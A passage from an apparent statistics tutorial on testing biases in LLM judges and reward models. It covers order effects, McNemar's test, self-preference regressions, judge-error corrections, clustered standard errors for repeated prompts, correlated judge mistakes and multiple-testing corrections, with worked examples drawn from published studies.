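Let a be the amount by which the attribute raises the probability of a win and s the amount by which coming first raises it. The answer with the attribute wins with probability 0.5 + a + s when it is first and 0.5 + a − s when it is second. The average of the two is 0.5 + a, so running every pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts removes the effect of order, provided that the two effects add in this way. The two verdicts on a pair then count as a single observation in the test. Randomising the order instead removes the effect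 only on average and leaves more noise, but it needs half as many calls to the judge.

Soumik measured position bias by giving five judges two identical answers, so any preference had to come from their order. All five scored 0.04 or less on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing the first answer.

Identical answers isolate position bias, but a judge can easily recognise them as identical and call a tie. Real pairs give more complete evidence. Soumik ran the same judges on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a public collection of answers with human preference labels, once in a single order and once in both. In the second run, he recorded a tie whenever the two orders gave different verdicts. The share of ties rose by 8 to 18 percentage points, depending on the judge. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the number of ties rose from 12 to 54. Some of these reversals must come from random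 variation between calls, but order probably accounts for many of the rest.

Order affected a fair number of individual verdicts but shifted the overall win rate only slightly. In the single-order run, the first answer won between 53% and 55% of each judge's decided comparisons. When he used both orders, the share fell to between 52% and 53%, close to the 52% in the human labels. These tests date from spring 2025, and a newer judge needs its own check.

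Order can enter a study by accident, as it did in the pairs used to test length. The longer answer came first in 34 of 50 pairs and second in 16, so position bias would add (34 − 16)/50, or 36%, of its own value to the length score. Position bias alone can't explain the strongest results. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 in favour of longer answers, while a judge that always chose the first answer would score only +0.36. But Claude's length score of −0.12 could come entirely from a position score of −0.33, which is a preference for the second answer.

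Soumik made a larger mistake by initially treating the first answer in every pair as the longer one. The corrected scores are positive for three judges, slightly negative for GPT-4o and negative for Claude, yet his main claims still include a preference for shorter answers "across all models". The formatting pairs originally had a similar flaw, because the Markdown answer always came first. After he added 50 pairs with the order reversed, four of the five judges still strongly preferred Markdown, with averaged scores between +0.40 and +0.76.

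Recording a tie when the orders disagree can also make a judge worse at identifying the better answer. On LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal, this rule lowered every judge's agreement with the correct answer by 1.5 to 11.1 points. On MT-Bench, it raised agreement with human labels by 0.7 to 4.7 points. People had called ties in 24% of the MT-Bench comparisons, so a judge that called more ties could match more human labels without getting better at telling good answers from bad.

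### Verdicts before and after a change

Some studies begin with pairs in which people have already chosen the better answer, then add a biasing feature to see whether the judge changes its verdict. The natural test is **McNemar's test**. Let b be the number of pairs on which the judge was right before the change and wrong after it, and c the number on which it was wrong before and right after. If the change has no systematic effect, the two kinds of reversal are equally likely. Pairs on which the judge stayed right or stayed wrong drop out, just as ties do in the binomial test. The usual approximation compares

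(|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c)

with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. When b + c is small, a binomial test on b and c gives an exact answer.

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this test in JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark covering 12 biases. They took pairs with human preferences and had Gemini-2.0-Flash rewrite them so that the worse answer gained a feature such as confident language or formatting and the better answer lost it. They tested 11 LLM judges and seven reward models. Their main measure is the bias sensitivity rate, the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong.

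The sensitivity rate can be well above zero without any bias. A judge whose verdicts vary from run to run would lose some correct ones even if the researcher left the answers unchanged. A narrow confidence interval around the rate is therefore no evidence of bias, and a test for bias also has to count reversals from wrong to right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a sensitivity rate of 10.2%, with a Wilson interval from 9.3% to 11.2%. It went from right to wrong on 384 pairs and from wrong to right on 291. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the judge's accuracy fell by only 2.1 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a much clearer case. It went from right to wrong on 1,087 pairs and from wrong to right on 118, and its accuracy fell by 21.5 points.

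For one of the reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the test on wins and losses gives a borderline p-value of 0.056, with 288 reversals one way and 243 the other. The average gap between the scores of the better and worse answers shrank from 9.15 to 8.54. This average also reflects changes that don't reverse a verdict, such as a lead that falls from 5 points to 3. But Zhou and colleagues don't report the standard deviation of the changes, so a reader can't test whether the drop could be due to chance.

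The test also pools several biases. The same reward model's sensitivity rate was 3.6% for citations of authorities and 20.4% for attractive formatting. We can learn little about either bias from a pooled p-value of 0.056, because the other changes could dilute a strong effect of formatting. Counting reversals in each direction separately for each bias would have been more informative.

The results on gender and race need a control. Zhou and colleagues put a statement such as "I am a woman" before the better answer and counted how often the model then chose the other one. Reward models switched to the worse answer more often than judges. This could reflect discrimination, but the models may also penalize any answer that begins with an irrelevant personal statement. Comparing different identities, or an identity with an equally irrelevant sentence on another subject, would separate the two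 explanations.

### Scores and verdicts compared

Three of the 12 biases in JudgeBiasBench apply only to LLM judges, and none applies only to reward models. The first of the three is position bias. The second is the bandwagon effect, which Zhou and colleagues tested by telling the judge that most people preferred the worse answer. To test the third, they inserted "wait, wait, wait… let me think about it" between the two answers, so that the second answer looked like a considered revision of the first. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the answers have no order, no text can come between them, and a statement about which of the two is more popular has no clear meaning.

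The position test also shows how much a fixed order can inflate a judge's measured accuracy. Zhou and colleagues put the better answer first in the original pairs and second in the altered ones. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was right on 86.4% of the originals. It was right on 66.4% of the original pairs for the bandwagon test, which used a separate sample of 500 and doesn't require the better answer to come first. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right on 83.0% of the originals in the position test and 57.4% in the bandwagon test.

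For biases that apply to both, scores usually carry more information. Suppose the reward differences on 400 independent prompts follow a normal distribution whose mean is 0.2 standard deviations. On average the t-test on scores gives

t = 0.2 × √400 = 4.0.

If a judge had exactly the same preferences but reported only which answer it preferred, it would choose the answer with the attribute in 57.9% of pairs. The standard error under the null hypothesis is 0.5/√400 = 0.025, so

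z = (0.579 − 0.5)/0.025 ≈ 3.2.

The researcher would need about 640 prompts instead of 400 to reach a z of 4.0 with verdicts. If a fifth of the judge's verdicts were random, with either answer equally likely to win, the expected win rate would fall to 56.3%, and z with 400 prompts would fall to about 2.5.

This advantage of scores depends on the shape of the distribution. In the previous section's example of 95 small gains and five large losses, the t-test showed no preference while the sign test showed an overwhelming one. A reward model with t = 4.0 also isn't necessarily more biased than a judge with z = 3.2, since identical preferences produced both figures.

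| | Reward model | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Output | a score for each answer | a win, loss or tie for each pair, or a short-scale grade |
| Neutral value | mean reward difference of 0 | win rate of 0.5 |
| Usual test | paired t-test or sign-flip test | exact binomial test, or t-test on 0, 0.5 and 1; McNemar's test before and after a change |
| Main nuisance | units that differ between models; a few very large differences | order, ties and variation between calls |
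| Natural effect size | mean difference divided by its standard deviation | win rate minus 0.5 |

### Grades and self-preference

Researchers often worry that a judge grading answers one at a time favours its own answers or those of models from the same company. Counterfactual pairs don't help much, because nobody can edit an answer so that only its author changes. Researchers have to compare answers from different models and allow for real differences in quality.

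*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) did this with 264 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Eleven models attempted each of the six problems four times, and mathematicians graded the solutions. Three of the models then graded the same solutions using the same marking scheme. For each solution, the paper subtracted the human grade from the grading model's, then compared the average difference for solutions by OpenAI's models with the average for the others.

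They tested the gap with a **label permutation test**. If a grader doesn't favour either group, the labels "OpenAI" and "other" are interchangeable. Shuffling them 10,000 times and recomputing the gap each time shows how large a gap can arise by chance. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the observed one. The test doesn't require grades to follow a particular distribution, which is useful when most of them are zero.

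On the published averages, o4-mini, an OpenAI model, gave OpenAI's models total grades about 8.5 points out of 42 higher than human graders did, and gave other models grades about 2.8 points higher. The difference of 5.7 points is about 60% of o4-mini's average grade. The same calculation gives about 27% for Claude 3.7 and about 10% for o3-mini, also in favour of OpenAI's models.

Petrov and colleagues instead report 41.3%, 8.1% and −3.7%, and conclude that o3-mini gave OpenAI's solutions fewer points. Their appendix defines each figure as the 95th percentile of the shuffled gaps, divided by the grader's average. That would measure how large a gap chance can produce, so it should not be negative. The figures would make sense if they were the observed gap minus this percentile. A negative value would then mean only that o3-mini's preference for OpenAI was not significant.

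The shuffling also treats 24 solutions from the same model as unrelated. A stricter test shuffles the labels between whole models. There are 330 ways to choose four models out of eleven, and only three give o4-mini a gap as large as the real one, so p is 0.009. For Claude 3.7, about 22 of the choices do, so p is 0.07. The evidence that o4-mini favours OpenAI's models holds under this test. The reason for the preference is less certain, because the human graders also found that some of OpenAI's models wrote unusually clear solutions.

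Subtracting the human grade assumes that the judge uses the scale in the same way as people. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, replace this assumption with a regression. For a judge j grading an answer on one dimension of quality d, such as completeness, they write

judge's grade = α + δⱼ + βⱼS + γⱼ·own + λ·family + η_d + error.

S is the average human grade. The constant δⱼ accounts for how lenient each judge is, βⱼ measures how strongly the judge's grades follow human ones, and η_d accounts for differences between dimensions. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. "Family" is 1 if another model from the same family wrote it. The coefficient γⱼ is the extra score a judge gives its own answers after adjusting for their human grades, and the test of self-preference is whether γⱼ differs from zero.

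In one of their illustrations, βⱼ is 0.8 and γⱼ is 0.25. If people grade two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.4 to the other model's answer and 0.65 to its own. Comparing the judge's average grades would show this 0.25 gap only if its own answers were as good as the other model's. Worse answers could hide the preference, and better ones would make it look larger than it is.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied the method to nine models' answers to 596 prompts. Three people graded every answer on six dimensions. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B graded its own answers lower than their quality warranted. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The effects were small, but average grades mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.00, and a preference of about 0.02 was comparable to the difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5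 Sonnet.

The method depends on the human grades, which were noisy. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.28 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), although all three graders gave the same grade 81% of the time. Noise in S can create apparent self-preference. Suppose a judge grades fairly and its own answers really are 0.1 better, but half of the variation in human grades within each group of answers is noise. The regression will then estimate βⱼ at about 0.5 instead of 1. It will attribute only 0.05 of the judge's higher grades for its own answers to quality, and the other 0.05 to self-preference.

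As a check, Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human grades with the average grades of judges from other families and got similar results. They also controlled for length and used a version of the regression designed for ordered grades. But a judge may favour a style that it also writes in, no matter who wrote the text. If people don't share this preference, the regression counts it as self-preference.

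### When the judge is the standard

A test of whether a judge prefers an attribute can use the judge's verdicts without correction. In Wang and colleagues' definition of a bias, however, the judge stands in for people. Their test of the judge's win rate accounts for random variation in its verdicts but not for any difference between its preferences and people's. Adding prompts makes the estimate of the judge's win rate more precise but does not bring that rate closer to the human one.

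Filtering with a judge has a similar effect. After editing their pairs, Zhou and colleagues discarded those on which Gemini-2.5-Pro's verdict no longer matched the original human preference, which removed 209 of 500 pairs for length and 103 of 500 for emotional tone. They wanted to remove edits that had changed which answer was better, but the filter would also remove pairs on which Gemini's own bias changed its verdict. If Gemini favours long answers, the remaining pairs make other judges with the same preference look better than they are.

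Arawjo simulated studies that use an LLM judge's grades to compare groups of answers of equal quality. When the judge was biased, tests at the 5% level often had false-positive rates far above 5%, even if the judge agreed well with people. For yes-or-no grades, a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) gave false positives in about 37% of studies. For grades from 1 to 5, the false-positive rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, and it returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99.

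A judge that agrees closely with humans can still produce more false positives, because its grades contain little noise. If it adds a small amount to the grade of every long answer, its grades will still follow human ones closely, but a test will easily detect a difference between long and short answers. Arawjo concludes that researchers should never test a judge's raw grades when they stand in for human ones. But in his simulations, the false-positive rate stayed at 5% for judges with noise but no bias. The rate rises when the bias differs between the groups, which is a serious risk when the groups differ in an attribute that may sway the judge.

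Arawjo also gives an example with real data, in which an LLM judge graded 860 discussion responses on four topics from an online course. The judge's agreement with people was "substantial" by the usual standards, but its grades produced a highly significant difference between topics, which he describes as entirely false. In a second example, with simulated data, the judge missed a real improvement. Instructions for plainer writing improved answers by 1.5 points out of 25 but also made them shorter, and the judge gave longer answers higher grades. With its grades, the estimated difference was −0.08 (interval −1.15 to 0.98). The correction he recommends, using human grades for only 15 items per condition, gave 1.43 (interval 0.53 to 2.32).

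That correction is prediction-powered inference. People grade a random sample of the items and the judge grades all of them. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average judge grade on all items + average of (human grade − judge grade) on the sample.

The second average estimates the judge's error, and the final interval includes the uncertainty in that estimate. Suppose a judge's win rate for an attribute is 0.45 on 1,000 pairs, but on 50 of them the human win rate is 0.08 higher than the judge's. The corrected win rate is 0.53. If both the verdicts and the human–judge differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.67. This interval includes 0.5, so the data no longer show a clear preference against the attribute.

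Arawjo ran corrected versions of nine common tests on about 3.7 million simulated datasets with no true difference, and the tests' false-positive rates stayed close to 5%. This result depends on choosing the items for human grading at random and not using them to tune the judge. He recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, with 15 as an absolute minimum.

A good judge also makes those labels go further. If n of N items have human labels and ρ is the correlation between human and judge grades, the labels are worth approximately

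n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

labels without the judge. With n = 50, N = 1,000 and ρ² = 0.4, that is about 81. Below a ρ² of about 0.2, Arawjo found the gain too small to justify using the judge.

For yes-or-no verdicts, Lee and colleagues use a different correction, which is familiar from medical testing. Let θ be the share of pairs in which people prefer the answer with the attribute. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the probability that it agrees when people prefer that answer, and its specificity, q₀, is the probability that it agrees when they don't. The judge's expected win rate is then

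p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₁ + q₀ − 1).

If people are evenly divided (θ = 0.5), a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 will still have a win rate of 0.60, which on 400 pairs is four standard errors above 0.5. The formula brings the estimate back to 0.5, but it divides by 0.6, which makes the standard error about 1.7 times as large, even before allowing for uncertainty in q₁ and q₀. As q₁ + q₀ approaches 1, the judge's verdicts become almost unrelated to human ones and the correction becomes unreliable.

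Arawjo notes that Lee and colleagues' method is designed for large samples. The method also requires q₁ and q₀ to be the same in the labelled pairs as in the pairs under test, so agreement rates from a general benchmark may not be suitable. A judge that recognises the better answer in 90% of ordinary pairs may do much worse when one answer contains an invented quotation, so people need to label some of the pairs that contain the attribute.

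## What counts as an independent observation

All the tests so far assume that the observations are independent, and in most of the examples each prompt supplied one observation. Real studies often collect several per prompt by sampling multiple answers, having several rewriters edit the same answer, paraphrasing a question, or asking a judge for repeated verdicts on one pair. The data then have more rows than prompts, and a test that treats every row as independent will overstate the evidence.

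The four reward differences from the earlier example (0.1, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.9) gave a t of 1.28 and a one-sided p-value of 0.15. Suppose each is an average over two rewriters, whose separate differences were 0.0 and 0.2 on the first prompt, 0.5 and 0.3 on the second, −0.1 and −0.3 on the third, and 0.8 and 1.0 on the fourth. A t-test that treats all eight rows as independent gives a t of 1.90 and a p-value just under 0.05. But the mean is still 0.3, and there are still only four prompts. The second rewriter's differences mostly repeat the first's and add no information about how the reward model would treat a fifth prompt.

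Counting repeated verdicts as separate observations can distort a test even more. If a judge prefers the answer with the attribute in 12 of 20 pairs, the one-sided binomial p-value is 0.25. If the researcher asks about each pair ten times and the judge never changes its verdict, the count becomes 120 out of 200 and the p-value falls to about 0.003.

### The design effect

Let bᵢ again be the attribute's effect on the score for prompt i, and let eᵢⱼ be whatever rewriter j's particular edit adds to it. Each row is then bᵢ + eᵢⱼ. Rows from the same prompt share bᵢ, so they are correlated, and if the edits' own contributions are unrelated, the correlation is

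r = Var(b) / [Var(b) + Var(e)].

Suppose every row has variance σ² and there are k rows per prompt. The sum of a prompt's rows has variance kσ² from the rows themselves plus k(k − 1)rσ² from the correlations between them. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the prompt's average, and dividing by N gives the variance of the mean over N independent prompts:

Var(mean) = (σ²/Nk) × [1 + (k − 1)r].

The first factor is the variance the researcher would calculate by treating all Nk rows as independent. The second, 1 + (k − 1)r, is the **design effect**. Dividing the number of rows by the design effect gives the number of independent rows that would carry the same information. For 240 prompts and three rewriters, which make 720 rows, the formula gives these results:

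| Correlation r | Design effect | Equivalent independent rows | True standard error ÷ naive one | False positives at a nominal 5%, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 720 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 480 | 1.22 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 360 | 1.41 | 12% |
| 1 | 3 | 240 | 1.73 | 17% |

At r = 0.5, the extra rewriters still help, raising the total from 240 to 360. But even an unlimited number of them would raise it only to N/r, or 480.

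Wang and colleagues report correlations of 0.53, 0.51 and 0.51 between the reward differences from their three pairs of rewriters. These figures are only illustrative, because they pool 4,320 cases from several attributes, and a researcher needs the correlation for the attribute under test. An attribute with a large average effect produces large differences with every rewriter, which raises the pooled correlation even if the rewriters disagree about individual prompts. The correlation for a single attribute is probably high for a fixed phrase such as "Hope this helps!", which every rewriter adds in nearly the same way, and lower for a loosely described style.

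They pooled the three rewriters when screening candidate attributes and when calculating intervals for formatting features such as bold type and lists. They don't say whether they averaged within prompts first, but this doesn't affect the conclusions about formatting features. Even if they counted every row separately and r were 1, the same intervals would exclude zero after all 14 were widened by a factor of 1.73.

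### How far repetition helps

Much of the current practice for handling repeated measurements in language-model evaluation comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The variance of the average score then has two parts:

Var(mean) = [Var(x) + E(σᵢ²)/K] / n,

where x is a model's expected score on a question, σᵢ² is the variance of its score on question i from one attempt to the next, K is the number of attempts per question and n is the number of questions. Repetition reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, with answers marked right or wrong and questions evenly spread from impossible to certain, two attempts per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. No number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds.

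Miller advises against setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses its words, to zero to remove random variation. If a judge prefers the answer with the attribute 60% of the time at its normal temperature, it may prefer that answer every time at zero. This rounding turns variation within prompts into variation between them. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, the lowest variance that repetition can reach is three times as high at temperature zero as at normal temperature. When a judge gives its verdict without reasoning first, the researcher can instead record the probability it assigns to each verdict, which removes the random variation without rounding.

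### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to average within each prompt and test the averages. This turns the 720 rows into 240 numbers, and the researcher can apply a t-test or a sign-flip test to them. The exact binomial test no longer works for a judge, because an average of three verdicts can be a fraction such as 0.67. A researcher who prefers to keep all the rows can use the sign-flip test by flipping the signs of each prompt's rows together.

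**Clustered standard errors** keep the rows but allow for the correlation between them. Miller took them from the social sciences, and for reward differences his formula amounts to

SE = (1/n) √[Σ_c (Σᵢ (dᵢ,c − d̄))²],

where n is now the number of rows, dᵢ,c is row i of prompt c and d̄ is the overall mean. The researcher subtracts the overall mean from every row, adds up the results within each prompt, squares these totals and adds them together, then takes the square root and divides by n. If the rows within a prompt are unrelated, their deviations tend to cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they rise and fall together, the totals are large. In the example of four prompts and two rewriters, the totals are −0.4, 0.2, −1.0 and 1.2. The clustered standard error is 0.203, compared with 0.158 for eight supposedly independent rows.

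Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic's models on three public tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM repeats each math question in ten languages. The last two columns are calculated from the design effect and are rough because the groups vary in size.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ naive standard error | Implied correlation | Equivalent independent questions |
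|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.1 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 | about 710 |

Clustering hardly matters on RACE-H, because that dataset has the fewest questions per group and the weakest correlation. It matters a great deal on DROP, because each passage has about 16 questions.

**Resampling whole prompts** is a version of the bootstrap. From 240 prompts, the researcher draws 240 with replacement, taking all of a prompt's rows each time it is drawn, and calculates the mean. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the means form the confidence interval. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses this method to test whether fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. Two of the test sets each contain 180 prompts, made up of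 six paraphrases of each of 30 questions. Kaplan resamples the 30 questions because, if answers to paraphrases of the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the 180 prompts would carry about as much information as 51 independent ones.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library whose `cluster_ci` function does this resampling. The library works on the table of individual results that evaluation software already produces, but adds no new statistical method. Chandrahas checked its bootstrap intervals on 200 simulated datasets, which is enough to catch a serious error but not to distinguish 95% coverage from 93%. Miller's factor of three comes from DROP, where different questions share a passage, but *evalci* wrongly attributes it to sampling the same question repeatedly.

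A **mixed-effects model** estimates the sources of variation separately. For reward differences it might be

dᵢⱼ = μ + bᵢ + cⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where μ is the average effect of the attribute, bᵢ is now prompt i's departure from it, cⱼ is rewriter j's and eᵢⱼ is what remains. The software estimates the variance of each term and uses these variances to calculate the standard error of μ. This takes more modelling assumptions than averaging, but it shows whether more prompts or more rewriters would improve the estimate most.

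### When the remedies agree

When there are many prompts with the same number of rows each, the first three remedies and a mixed-effects model without the rewriter term all give the same mean and almost the same standard error. When the number of rows varies between prompts, they can estimate different quantities. Suppose 50 prompts have three rows each and a mean difference of 1, and another 50 have one row each and a mean difference of 0. Averaging within prompts first gives 0.5, whereas the mean of all 200 rows is 0.75. Wang and colleagues define the mean reward difference R(A) so that each prompt has equal weight, so 0.5 is the right estimate of it.

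Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters, however many rows each contains. In the example with four prompts, averaging within each prompt first gives a standard error of 0.235, but Miller's formula gives 0.203 because it in effect divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of prompts, 4, while the ordinary standard deviation divides by 3. Comparing the result with a normal distribution adds to the error, because four prompts give only a rough estimate of the variance. Even if the prompt averages are normally distributed, a two-sided test at 5% then produces false positives about 19% of the time with four prompts, 7% with 20, and about the intended 5% with 240.

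Many statistical packages correct for having few clusters by enlarging the standard error slightly and using a t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters. The bootstrap is also unreliable with few prompts, since it resamples the same ones. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) puts the minimum for normal approximations at a few hundred data points, which for clustered data means a few hundred clusters.

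### Prompts that come from the same scenario

Prompts can also depend on one another. For each of their 20 topics, Wang and colleagues had one language model invent scenarios and another write several prompts for each scenario. Their published samples on made-up events include a question about whether an update secretly let PlayStation and PC players of *Elden Ring* play together, and a nearly identical question about *Baldur's Gate 3*. A reward model is likely to treat answers to the two questions similarly.

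Even a weak correlation between prompts from the same scenario can matter. If 240 prompts came from 30 scenarios with eight prompts each, and the prompt averages within a scenario had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 1.7 and the prompts would carry as much information as about 141 independent ones. Wang and colleagues report ordinary t-tests with no adjustment for scenarios, so their standard errors may be somewhat too small. Clustering the standard errors at the highest level at which the researcher sampled independently corrects for this. Clustering by scenario also accounts for any correlation between prompts, answers and rewrites within a scenario. If the claim is about datasets in general, the datasets are the units.

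### What more prompts cannot average out

Clustering by prompt can't account for anything that all the prompts have in common, such as the effects of using one rewriter for every edit. One possible bias that Wang and colleagues tested was a preference for long, multi-sentence bullets in answers to requests for TikTok ideas. The mean reward difference was 6.37 points when GPT-5 mini made the edits, 0.27 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.99 with Grok 4.1 Fast, for an average of 2.54.

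A test clustered by prompt would find overwhelming evidence that this average is above zero. Even if the three sets of differences were perfectly correlated, t would be about 6.8. But that test treats the three rewriters as the only ones of interest. A t-test with the rewriter as the unit has only three observations, and gives a t of 1.3 and a one-sided p-value of 0.16. With so few units, this test would miss many real effects. Wang and colleagues instead tested each rewriter separately and required an effect from at least two, which this attribute did not show. One reason for the disagreement may be that only 77% of the rewrites for this attribute contained it in their quality checks, compared with more than 90% for every other attribute.

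Judges pose the same problem. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses mixed-effects models to estimate how much results depend on the judge, the wording of its instructions and the temperature. Leaving out temperature and interactions between the factors, the variance of an average grade is roughly

σ²_items/N + σ²_wording/V + σ²_judge/J,

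for N items, V wordings and J judges. Only the first term shrinks as the researcher adds items. Suppose different judges' win rates for an attribute have a standard deviation of 0.05. With 10,000 pairs, one judge's win rate has a standard error of about 0.005, but as an estimate of how judges in general would vote, its standard error is still at least 0.05.

Adding data can therefore make a confidence interval less trustworthy, because the interval narrows around one judge's answer. In one of Messing's simulations, the coverage of ordinary 95% intervals fell from 42% to 7% as the number of items grew. In another, based on 4,676 comparisons from the public voting site Chatbot Arena, coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons but only 78% with 2,000. The "true" value in the second simulation was the average over the same three judges and five wordings, so the result shows how poorly one configuration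 represents that panel, not how far the panel is from human opinion.

Across Messing's applications, the usual standard errors are 40 to 60% smaller than those that include these sources of variance, so the corrected ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. In the safety application, three judges classified responses to 141 prompts under five wordings and three temperatures, eight times each, for 50,760 calls in total. Disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for 44% of the variance and wording for about 4%, but Messing deliberately used similar wordings and regards the 4% as a lower bound.

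The format of the verdict also matters. When judges graded answers for conservatism from 1 to 5, differences between judges accounted for 1.7% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular items for another 12.8%. When they chose between two answers, these shares were 20.7% and 29.7%. The two set-ups differed in more than the scale, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format, but it suggests that studies based on pairwise verdicts have more reason to use several judges. Three judges still give only a rough estimate of how much judges vary.

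Whether to include this variance depends on the claim. Testing whether one particular judge, with the instructions it will actually receive, prefers bold type doesn't require sampling other judges, and a claim about one reward model doesn't require other reward models. But a claim that an attribute makes answers seem worse to capable judges requires more than one judge, and almost any claim about an attribute requires more than one rewriter.

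### Judges that make the same mistakes

Several judges provide less evidence than their number suggests if they share training data or learned from one another's outputs. The design effect applies here too, so if the errors of three judges have pairwise correlations of 0.5, averaging their grades reduces the error variance only as much as 1.5 independent judges would.

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, looked for such dependence among 18 models from six families. They examined mistakes because a question usually has only one right answer, so agreement on it is weak evidence of dependence. The models answered 1,000 multiple-choice biology and psychology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. For each pair of models, the researchers measured a question's difficulty by the share of the other 16 models that got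 it wrong. They then used logistic regression to estimate each model's probability of failing at that difficulty.

Their first measure, the Behavioral Entanglement Index, is

BEI = (1/T) Σ aₜʷ (Yᵢₜ Yⱼₜ − pᵢₜ pⱼₜ),

where T is the number of questions, Yᵢₜ is 1 if model i gets question t wrong, pᵢₜ is its estimated probability of doing so, and aₜ is the share of the other models that got the question right. If two models fail independently at a given difficulty, the expected index is zero. The exponent w gives more weight to shared failures on easy questions, which are harder to explain by chance. The second measure, Cumulative Information Gain, covers questions that both models got wrong and counts how much more often they chose the same wrong option than its popularity among the other models would predict. For both measures, Kuai and colleagues simulated independent models to obtain p-values,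 then corrected these for the number of pairs.

The study found strong dependence between models in the same family, such as the Llama models, but also between models from different companies. For example, GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make the same mistakes. The study can't establish why. Shared training data is one possible cause. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, because strong models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

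Kuai and colleagues then tested whether judges are too lenient towards models whose mistakes resemble their own. On law and business questions, they measured how much less often a judge was right when it approved a given model's answers than when it approved answers in general. This shortfall had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the first measure and 0.52 with the second (p = 0.002 for both). On a separate set of mathematics problems, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.46 (p about 0.02).

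These p-values match the standard formula for 34 independent judge–model pairs on the first set and 26 on the second. Those counts fit two judges each assessing 17 other models on the first set and 13 on the second, although the paper names three judges. The same models appear under each judge, so the pairs are not independent. In the worst case, where both judges' results for a model always agree, the p-values would be 0.03 to 0.04 on the first set and 0.12 to 0.13 on the second. The mathematics result for the first measure also depends on w. Kuai and colleagues tried six values, and only w = 1 gave a significant correlation.

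Both measures concern mistakes on exam questions, not preferences between answers. Two judges might make unrelated mistakes on biology questions and still both favor flattering answers, so low dependence by these measures doesn't show that a panel is free of shared biases.

Kuai and colleagues also tried giving less weight to judges that depended on one another or on the model they were judging. On 500 new questions, a majority vote of three judges was right 84.7% of the time, and the weighted vote was right 88.2%. But weighting the judges by accuracy alone reached 88.1%, so nearly all the improvement came from relying more on the more accurate judges.

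## Correcting for many tests

An audit that uses a suitable test on independent prompts can still report biases that don't exist if it runs enough tests, and audits of reward models often run hundreds. Zang and colleagues crossed 26 models with ten perturbations and five subsets of RM-Bench, which makes 1,300 tests. If no perturbation had any effect, about 65 of the tests would still be significant at the 0.05 level without a correction. Wang and colleagues studied only one reward model, but their search considered up to 320 attributes on each of 20 topics, or up to 6,400 candidates.

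For m independent tests of true null hypotheses at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵐ, which is 40% for ten tests and 99.4% for a hundred.

### Two error rates

Suppose a family of tests produces D discoveries (rejected null hypotheses), of which V are false. The **family-wise error rate** is the probability that V is at least 1. The **false discovery rate** is the average of V/D over many repetitions of the study, where V/D counts as zero if D is zero.

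An audit that reports 40 biases, two of them false, has made a family-wise error, but only 5% of its discoveries are false. If every null hypothesis is true, any discovery is false, so the family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate are equal. Otherwise the false discovery rate can't be higher than the family-wise rate and is often much lower. The false discovery rate is an average over repeated audits, so even when it is controlled at 5%, more than 5% of the discoveries in a particular audit can be false.

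### Four procedures

Take m tests and a target rate α, and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.

The **Bonferroni** correction rejects every hypothesis with a p-value of at most α/m. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of each test's chance of a false positive, which is at most m × α/m = α. This holds for any dependence between the tests.

**Holm** compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), then α/(m − 2), and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. It also controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence, and it rejects everything Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more. So there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni, although it is easier to apply by hand and gives simple confidence intervals.

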